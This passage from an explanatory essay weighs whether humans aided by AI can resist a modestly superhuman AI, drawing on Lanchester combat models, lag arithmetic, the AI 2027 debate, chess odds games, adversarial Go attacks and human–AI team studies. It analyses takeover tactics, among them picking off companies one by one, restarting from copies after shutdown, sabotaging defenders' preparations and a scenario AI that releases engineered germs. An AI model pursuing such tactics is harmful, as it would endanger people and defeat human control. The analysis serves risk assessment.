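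The lead could also widen. Once AI and robots can do most work, a country could turn its output into more workers, and larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another, and the larger initially grows at 10 percent a year and the smaller at 5 percent. The larger is three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times after nine. After ten years the equation gives infinite output for the larger economy, so it must stop being accurate before then.

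Trade changes who benefits from this. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries producing the other three-quarters traded freely among themselves, their combined economy would be larger and would pull ahead. In Davidson's model, a country or group of countries can outgrow the others by cutting off trade with them only if it produces more than half of world output.

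Davidson also considers a company that has $1 trillion of physical capital, such as robots and factories, and nine months before rivals match its AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion. But Davidson thinks such fast doubling is unlikely soon after AI reaches human level. He estimates about one doubling a year, so the same growth would take nine years. In a later note, he calls fast doubling more plausible if AI first spends some time improving its own software.

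### Numbers against quality

In a direct fight, a few very capable fighters may face many weaker ones. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for such battles in 1916, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains them using a red force of *R* fighters and a green force of *G*. Each red fighter can destroy *r* opponents per unit of time and each green fighter *g*. If everyone can aim at any opponent, then:

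d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

It follows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle. Red wins if this quantity is positive, and green wins if it is negative. A force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, so this result is called the square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force both shoots more and spreads the enemy's fire over more fighters.

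The linear law applies if fighters meet only in single combat, or if both sides fire blindly into an area. Strength is then quality multiplied by numbers, so a force outnumbered 100 to 1 needs more than 100 times its opponent's quality to win, compared with more than 10,000 times under the square law.

MacKay shows how tactics can move a battle from one law towards the other. Suppose red has twice as many fighters, but green's are three times as good. If everyone fights at once, red's strength is 4 and green's is 3, so red wins. If green can split red in half and fight the halves one after the other, green wins with about 58 percent of its fighters left. Splitting the enemy further helps even more. A force outnumbered 100 to 1 needs 10,000 times its opponents' quality if it fights them all at once, but only about 100 times if it can fight them in 100 equal groups, one after another.

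An AI trying to take over 100 companies would likewise find it much easier to deal with them one by one, before any could warn the others. People get the full benefit of their numbers only if they share warnings quickly and respond together. A larger side can also have trouble using its numbers even when it knows about the threat. MacKay describes a small, much better armed force that is surrounded and so always has someone to shoot at, while most of its opponents can't use their weapons. At least early in the battle, that force may need only the advantage the linear law requires.

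Chimpanzees take numbers into account too. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review, reports that in experiments where researchers played recordings of an unfamiliar male's call, only parties with at least three adult males approached. Together with mathematical models, such experiments suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber their rivals by about 1.5 to 1. Under the square law, that ratio would make them 2.25 times as strong as equally skilled rivals.

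Real battles fit the equations poorly. MacKay reports that the best-fitting exponents vary so much between battles that the equations are of little use for predicting any particular one. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) finds that the square law predicts German losses at Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, worse than a simple average does. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, compared battles from 1600 to 1900 with battles from 1904 to 1991 and found that the relationship between force size and losses hardly changed, although Lanchester's theory implies that modern firearms should have made numbers count for more.

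"Quality" is even harder to define for an AI. In Lanchester's equations, it is the rate at which a fighter destroys opponents, and no test of reasoning or programming measures that. A modestly superhuman AI might be far more than 100 times as good as a person at finding flaws in software but no better at guarding a building. It also need not be outnumbered if it can run many copies of itself.

### How much a delay matters

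People with AI tools may have systems that are only slightly behind the strongest. Suppose that the strongest AI's capability doubles every *D* months and the next-best AI follows the same path *L* months later. The ratio of their capabilities is then 2^(*L*/*D*). The scenario *AI 2027* imagines the leading company's competitors three to nine months behind, which gives these ratios:

| Lag | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
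|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 8 | 512 |

In 2026 one forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.5 months. At that rate, an AI could complete tasks about 2.5 times as long as those an AI six months behind it could complete.

These ratios don't convert directly into power. Suppose one AI can finish tasks that take a person 64 hours and its rival can finish only one-hour tasks. If the job that decides a contest takes a person half an hour, both can do it and the factor of 64 hardly matters. If it takes two hours, only the stronger system can do it. The ratio also can't serve directly as the measure of fighting quality in Lanchester's equations. Under the square law, 64 times the quality would offset being outnumbered 8 to 1, but there is no reason to think that an AI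 becomes twice as good at fighting each time the length of the tasks it can finish doubles.

The formula also keeps the lag fixed while progress speeds up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, once relied on a similar idea in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others could often have conquered them. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. A company could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb.

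Kokotajlo later explained a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world). He had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. If a company is 60 discoveries ahead and its rival makes 10 a month, the rival is six months behind. If shared research raises the rival's pace to 100 a month, the same lead is only 18 days.

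A six-month lag grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 64 only if the doubling time falls from six months to one while the lag stays the same. If the lag also falls to one month, the ratio is still 2. Kokotajlo compares the companies to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. The lag therefore depends heavily on whether the leader's progress comes from its own secret discoveries or from research that everyone can use. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage.

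### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the *AI 2027* scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 silently infects almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030, then triggers the germs with a chemical spray. Yet in the same scenario, cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

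Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, so a germ that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would reach fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. Buterin still expects some harm to people, but thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI from attacking if it already had a powerful position to lose.

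In comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a rival company with a friendly AI could foil any particular attack. But he thought a six-month lead was probably too big, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expected that making one would set a company back by more than three months. If capability doubles monthly, a company that starts three months behind and spends three more on safety falls from 1/8 of the leader's capability to 1/64.

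Davidson answered that a six-month delay seemed fine because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build. Much of this disagreement comes from applying the same lag to things that grow at different speeds. If software capability doubles every month and physical capital doubles every year, a defender six months behind is at a 64-fold disadvantage in software but only 1.4-fold in factories and robots. Kokotajlo's worry is therefore most serious for attacks that need little equipment, such as breaking into networks, while Davidson's answer works better for a takeover that needs an army of robots.

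Slow construction hurts defenders too. Air filters protect a country only after workers or robots have fitted them in millions of buildings, while an attacker may need just one laboratory. Defenders have good reason to start building before the attacker has a weapon, because the six months then matter less.

A strong second AI also might not defend anyone. Buterin's argument requires that the leading AI doesn't control everyone's physical security, can't disable all other defences at once and hasn't persuaded people that they need no defences. Kokotajlo expects the leading company to absorb or crush its rivals before then, which would leave no independent second AI. Abram Demski, another participant, notes that if the best AIs had joined forces, they could supply bad defensive technology. Davidson suggests asking human experts to list the most promising defences independently, so that a suspicious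 gap in the AI's own list would stand out. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's employees would agree on what such a gap meant.

Even a defender who is willing to act can act too late. Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps pace, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before they became a problem. A defender can also survive an attack and still lose. Kokotajlo points out that France could make its power grid impossible to hack and still be defeated by an army of robots built by the world's largest economies.

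The two sides agree that more time would help. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a plan to slow AI research and spread power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Under the plan, developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade. In the lag formula, slower research lengthens the doubling time, and spreading access to strong AI can shorten the lag. If the doubling time rose from one month to six and the lag fell from six months to three, the leader's advantage would drop from a factor of 64 to a factor of 1.4.

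## Handicap games between people and stronger machines

Chess players have long evened out differences in skill by removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the game starts. These *odds* games measure how much extra material makes a weaker side equal to a stronger one, which had to be assumed in the formal models. No human can now beat a top chess engine with equal pieces, so odds games are one of the few contests in which people regularly play a clearly superhuman opponent and have a real chance of winning.

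### What a rating gap means

The Elo system turns a difference in rating into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of:

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A player 200 rating points behind should score 24 percent, one 400 points behind 9 percent, and one 700 points behind about 1.7 percent. The formula also converts a score into a rating gap. Someone who scores 25 percent is performing about 190 points below the opponent, so match results can show how many rating points a handicap is worth.

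FIDE, the international chess federation, requires a rating of 2,500 for the grandmaster title, and only a few dozen players are rated above 2,700. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. Ratings on Lichess, the website that hosts most of the games below, run well above FIDE's.

### From a pawn to a queen

In 2007 the chess engine Rybka started a pawn down against grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and won. A year later it started without a knight against a player two ranks below grandmaster and lost 4–0. A later engine, Komodo, started two pawns down against grandmaster Alex Lenderman and won 2–1, according to Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo (*Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight"*, 2020).

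In April 2020 a knight was still too large a handicap for the chess engine Komodo, which lost 5–1 to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, as Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*. Smerdon said that about three-quarters of the predictions, including many by grandmasters, had favoured the computer. After a bad blunder in the first game, he exchanged pieces whenever it was safe and won the endgames.

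The balance changed when programmers began to train an engine for odds games. Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network engine, began playing on Lichess without one of its knights in November 2023. The first version used an ordinary network with a setting called *contempt*, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker and so prefer complicated positions. Volunteers then trained new networks on games between that version and an engine that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

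Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) lets us compare the two versions of Leela. In March 2024 grandmaster David Navara beat the old version 7–3. In December the new version beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, 9.5–4.5. In the games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Navara scored 75 percent and Liang 20 percent. By the Elo formula, that is a swing of about 430 points in nine months, with the handicap unchanged. This estimate is based on only 16 games, but slower games also suggest an improvement. With 15 minutes per player, the new version won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against Lenderman, whereas Komodo had scored only a third of the points in three earlier knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

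In the table, "15+10" means 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. Komodo was the engine in the first match and Leela in the rest.

| Date | Human side | FIDE rating | Engine gives | Time | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Smerdon | 2,508 | knight | 15+10 | 83% |
| March 2024 | Navara | 2,701 (rapid) | knight | mostly 3+2 | 70% |
| December 2024 | Liang | 2,687 | knight | mostly 3+2 | 32% |
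| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | 2,473 | knight | 60+30 | 56% |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | about 2,800 | knight | 3+2 | 13% |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | about 2,800 | rook | 3+2 | 32% |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | average 2,166 | rook | 90+30 | 29% |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | over 2,700 (blitz) | queen for a knight | 3+1 | 59% |

Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, did better than most. Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) reports that before that match, players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version, without a win. In the last row of the table, Leela started without its queen and Xiong without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several other grandmasters tried that handicap and none came close to an even score at that speed.

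### Why time helps people so much

Benjamin is rated far below Nakamura, yet Benjamin won with an extra knight and Nakamura lost badly. Benjamin had an hour per game, and Kaufman reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) that Leela took only a second or two per move.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates how much extra thinking time helps people who start a rook ahead. Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters but at 2,321 in the slow Jerusalem games, so the extra time helped the human side by nearly 600 points. The true figure may differ somewhat, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings. The report also estimates that in slow games, a fair opponent for Leela would be rated about 2,600 if starting a knight ahead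 and about 2,400 if starting a rook ahead. Playing slowly therefore helped people about three times as much as getting a rook instead of a knight.

This supports the earlier argument that people can narrow a gap in efficiency by slowing things down. Leela's 18 wins at rook odds in Jerusalem depended on tactics that masters can usually see with enough time. The humans had to find such tactics repeatedly, and eventually missed one. No one won a game there with less than 97 percent accuracy, by Lichess's measure of how closely moves match an engine's choices, and some people lost with 92 percent.

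Leela's style makes those mistakes more likely. Leela avoids equal trades because they increase its relative disadvantage in material. A side with 8 points of material against 9 has 89 percent as much as its opponent, but only 80 percent after each side loses 4 points. Leela also plays moves that would be bad against a perfect opponent. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but one who knows an opponent's habits can win more often by exploiting them.

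The odds bots show that a head start can lose much of its value without any change in the rules. In 2020 the evidence suggested that an extra knight would protect a typical grandmaster in a 15-minute game, but by 2024 that advantage was no longer enough. Leela improved largely through training for odds games against a model of the people it would face. Estimates of how well starting resources protect people from AI could likewise be too high if they are based on tests of systems that weren't trained to play from a disadvantage.

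The head starts in these games are also small. By the textbook values, a full set of pieces apart from the king is worth 39 points, and a knight is worth 3. A player with an extra knight therefore has about 8 percent more material than the engine, and a player with an extra queen has only 30 percent more. People facing a modestly superhuman AI might start with 99 times its resources. An ordinary club player with a full set would beat Leela if it had only a king and two pawns.

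### The room above the champion

Vinding uses chess to challenge a common picture of intelligence, in which a dull person and Albert Einstein are almost equal and future AI is far above both. Computers first beat a chess novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. If all humans were nearly equal, computers should have gone from beating a novice to beating the champion quickly. By contrast, Vinding gives perfect play a rating of 3,600, which is only a little above the champion's.

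Engines already have higher ratings than that. *Leela Chess Zero traps Stockfish with BLACK* lists Stockfish at 3,862 and Leela at 3,822 in an engine championship. Taken at face value, Stockfish's rating is 980 points above the highest human rating ever, and the champion's expected score falls from 1.7 percent to about 0.35 percent, or one point in roughly 280 games. But those ratings come from engines playing each other, so they aren't exactly comparable to human ratings. The highest possible rating is also hard to measure, because top engines draw most games that start from the normal position, and a perfect player could gain few rating points from opponents who keep drawing.

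Even with the higher figure, the gap between a beginner and the champion is more than two and a half times the gap between the champion and Stockfish, so Vinding is right that the human range is wide.

But level games don't measure all of an engine's skill. An engine that starts a knight down should lose against perfect play, so it scores only through its opponent's mistakes. Leela became hundreds of points better at playing from this position in less than a year, and no rating list shows how much further an engine could improve. Yet the head starts also show how much of a gap in skill a modest resource can offset. If Leela's engine rating applied on the human scale, a 2,600-rated player would score about 0.1 percent against it in a level game and 50 percent with an extra knight.

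### How people beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, people have beaten superhuman programs without a head start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, which is normally too strong for top professionals. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs can beat it.

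In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker sets up a small group, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere as if the ring were safe, and by the time it responds, the ring is lost and usually the game too.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. The player beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, while each examined 100,000 positions per move. The player also won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available on a popular Go server. The player won another game after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that a strong player would normally give a much weaker one.

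The flaw proved difficult to repair. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others. One trained KataGo over repeated rounds against new attackers, and the other used a different type of neural network. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91 percent of their games against the version KataGo's developers had retrained. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same encirclement.

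In the Go experiments, people used a weaker AI tool to search for a flaw in a stronger system, understood the flaw it found, and then exploited it themselves. No chimpanzee could do anything like this. The experiments are some of the best evidence that people with AI tools are in a different position from people alone. They also show that a system can be far above human level on average and still fail badly in positions its training rarely covered.

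The method requires access to the system being attacked, though. The attacker learned from a very large number of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and it could lose any number of them. People could test a company's AI in the same way if the company let them, but not a system that its owner kept secret. A system that learned during use might also stop losing to a trick after a few losses. And an AI could use the method against people by practising against copies of the systems they rely on for defence, much as Leela's odds networks practised against imitations of human players.

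### What a board leaves out

People have several advantages in the real world that these games leave out. A grandmaster who is losing to Leela can't change the rules, refuse to let it move or switch off its computer. Governments and companies can do the equivalent to an AI while they control the law and the machines it runs on. The grandmaster also plays alone, which may be the most important difference. With an extra knight and advice from an ordinary modern engine, even a club player should beat Leela nearly every time, though such wins wouldn't show whether people add anything to the team.

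Other omissions make the games overstate people's chances. Both players can see every threat on the board, whereas in a real conflict an AI could prepare an attack where nobody is looking. People could also hide plans from an AI, but software acts quickly and in many places at once, so secrecy probably favours the AI. Turns also protect the slower player, because Leela must wait for a reply however fast it calculates. Outside a game, the faster side can act several times before the other responds.

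New technology could help either side. A rook has the same powers throughout a game, but research can make an old weapon or defence useless, just as iron-hulled steamships made wooden fleets obsolete. If AI does research faster than people can, their equipment may lose its value. If people can use nearly equal AI for their own research, most of the AI's research advantage disappears.

Unlike chess players, who can't alter the board, people can also change the systems they need to defend. Before any attack, they can redesign a network, disconnect a power station or add a second water supply, and for now they own nearly all the physical equipment needed for such work. But an AI that people shut down in one data centre could restart from a copy elsewhere, whereas a captured chess piece stays off the board. The ability to make these changes therefore favours people mainly while they control where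 AI systems can run.

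## Experiments comparing people, AI, and the two together

A club player who uses an engine's advice to beat Leela may be adding nothing to that advice. To find out what the person contributes, researchers have to test the person, the AI and the pair on the same task. If people can keep pace with AI by using it, the pair should do at least as well as the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI, and the two together, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine 370 results measured in different ways, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

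The pairs did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would beat about 74 percent of people working alone, but only about 41 percent of results from the better of the two. The second comparison varied a lot between experiments:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (*g*) | 95% interval |
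|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creation tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture or a document and let the AI fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

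### When overruling the AI pays

Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference to how well they did together. In one set of experiments, people and an AI judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the pair 69 percent. Another experiment used the same set-up to classify photographs of birds. The AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

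It gets harder for a person to improve on an AI's answers as the AI gets better. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. If a person overrules it 10 times and is right 3 times, they fix 3 answers and spoil 7, so the pair scores 86. To beat the AI alone, the person must be right in more than half of the disagreements. If the AI gets 99 right, there is only one mistake to find, and a person who corrects it but also overrules two correct answers lowers the score to 98.

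People could match the AI by always deferring to it, as they can in chess. Even without doing that, the people judging hotel reviews closed 14 of the 18 points between themselves and the AI. Across all the experiments where the AI was stronger, people with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.74 and trailed the AI by an average of 0.54, so using the AI closed very roughly three-fifths of the gap.

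Few of these experiments used AI systems like today's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. The designs may also have given people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the same 74 papers and finds tentative signs that pairs did better when people were told after each answer whether it was right. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where working together might matter most.

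### Trials with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

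The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI systems tested were probably out of date by publication.

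Two medical trials show how much the results can vary even with the same model. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In 2025, Goh and colleagues reported a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

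Members of the public got much less from AI. Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time, but people who consulted the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used other sources. The weak point in this trial was the conversation between person and model, in which many people left out important symptoms or missed the right suggestion among several.

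METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR chose at random whether the programmer could use AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected to be 24 percent faster and afterwards still believed they had been 20 percent faster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats such misjudgements as at least as important as the slowdown. Coding agents are now far more capable, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programming today. But people who misjudge how much an AI helps them will also misjudge when to rely on it.

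### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Access to similar tools had apparently removed most of Kasparov's advantage.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time, was eliminated early. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing their computers, such as choosing which positions to examine more deeply. Chess engines at the time calculated better than any person but still misjudged some long-term features of a position, so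 a person could notice their errors.

People were therefore still improving on the best engines' play at least eight years after an engine beat the world champion. This is encouraging about a modestly superhuman AI, because people still helped the team even though the engine was better than any individual person. The advantage probably didn't last, although the lack of recent team tournaments, which Barak and Edelman noted, doesn't show whether it did.

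Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, doesn't settle the matter either. Most games between leading players are now draws. If perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a person with useful ideas can't turn a well-defended game into a win. A business or an army has no such limit on how well it can do, so a person might keep adding something there for longer. But AI may go from modestly to vastly superhuman much faster than chess engines did.

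### Forecasting and running a business

Barak and Edelman expected AI's advantage to be smallest in long-range judgement. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on moderately difficult questions, because simple rules can answer the easiest ones and skill doesn't help with the most chaotic.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which people and AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and an 80 percent forecast for an event that happens scores 0.04. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best model. The best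 models had already passed the general public. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year.

That contest was close, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of forecasting would suggest, but AI was still improving. The result is also weak evidence about planning over decades, because a benchmark needs questions whose answers will be known soon. A company choosing between two factories has to forecast conditions many years ahead, and it never finds out what would have happened if it had built the other one.

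Tests of AI managers involve longer chains of decisions. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average over five runs, while the only person to try the task ended with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with less than the original $500. Some agents acted as if a delivery had arrived before it had, then behaved erratically when they found no stock.

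Real customers were harder to deal with. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and let staff talk it into discounts, and the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The shop did better later in the year with newer models and stricter procedures.

Claude lost money through poor bookkeeping and a reluctance to refuse people. Better training can correct both, so these failures don't support Barak and Edelman's argument from unpredictability. Results from one shop are also hard to interpret. Barak and Edelman point out that even human leaders can succeed in one company and fail in a similar one, as Steve Jobs did at Apple and NeXT. Neither business test included a person with an AI adviser, the competitor that matters in their thought experiment about two firms.

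### The Navier–Stokes proofs

In one case from research mathematics, one group relied on a huge number of agents and another on two mathematicians working closely with AI. The case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question of whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down had been open for roughly 90 years. In this breakdown, called *blowup*, the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer. Its rules allow a proof of blowup in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, but a proof without any force is stronger, because the flow must then break down by itself.

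On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to produce a version that Lean could check. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Those tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison uses because the cost of the unreleased model is unknown.

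Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had privately collaborated on related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and started from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method, which repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The larger motion amplifies each correction until the correction dominates the flow. After a breakthrough in mid-August, they had proofs of blowup with a smooth force for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called this a remarkable achievement. He noted that the arguments contained significant AI input and that the two had spent weeks reworking them.

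*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes how Buckmaster and Alpöge went further in November, using AI heavily to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. They first built an approximate numerical solution that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations.

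This doesn't show that people with AI do better than AI alone. People had a part in both proofs, and the second came ten weeks after the first, when better models may have been available. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first described its run as needing very little human input, but that a whole team turned out to have worked on it, trying easier problems first. Nobody repeated either project without the people.

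The dispute over credit makes their contribution even harder to measure. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI's choice of a problem with an outside force was no coincidence, since almost nobody else was working on that route. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. Willison observes that knowing a solution exists might be enough to make a company spend millions looking for it, in which case part of what people contributed was knowing where to look.

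People may also have contributed clarity, which a count of solved problems leaves out. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians weren't learning much from OpenAI's proof. By contrast, Tao describes the November proof for the Euler equations as human-readable, and says the general strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof is clear, though the paper still needs to be written up properly. Some of that clarity probably came from mathematicians who wanted to understand the proofs they had.

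*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling September's events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". If the comparison holds, mathematicians might go through a period like the early years of human–computer chess teams, when a person could still improve on the machine's play. That period could be much shorter than it was in chess.

### Improving the result and deciding what happens

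A person can decide what an AI works on even if they add nothing to the quality of its work. OpenAI's mathematicians may have supplied few of the ideas in the proof, but the company's staff chose the problems, committed the computing power and decided when to publish. Similarly, three researchers set the question and the rules for including studies in the 2026 meta-analysis, though AI agents did most of the reading and calculation.

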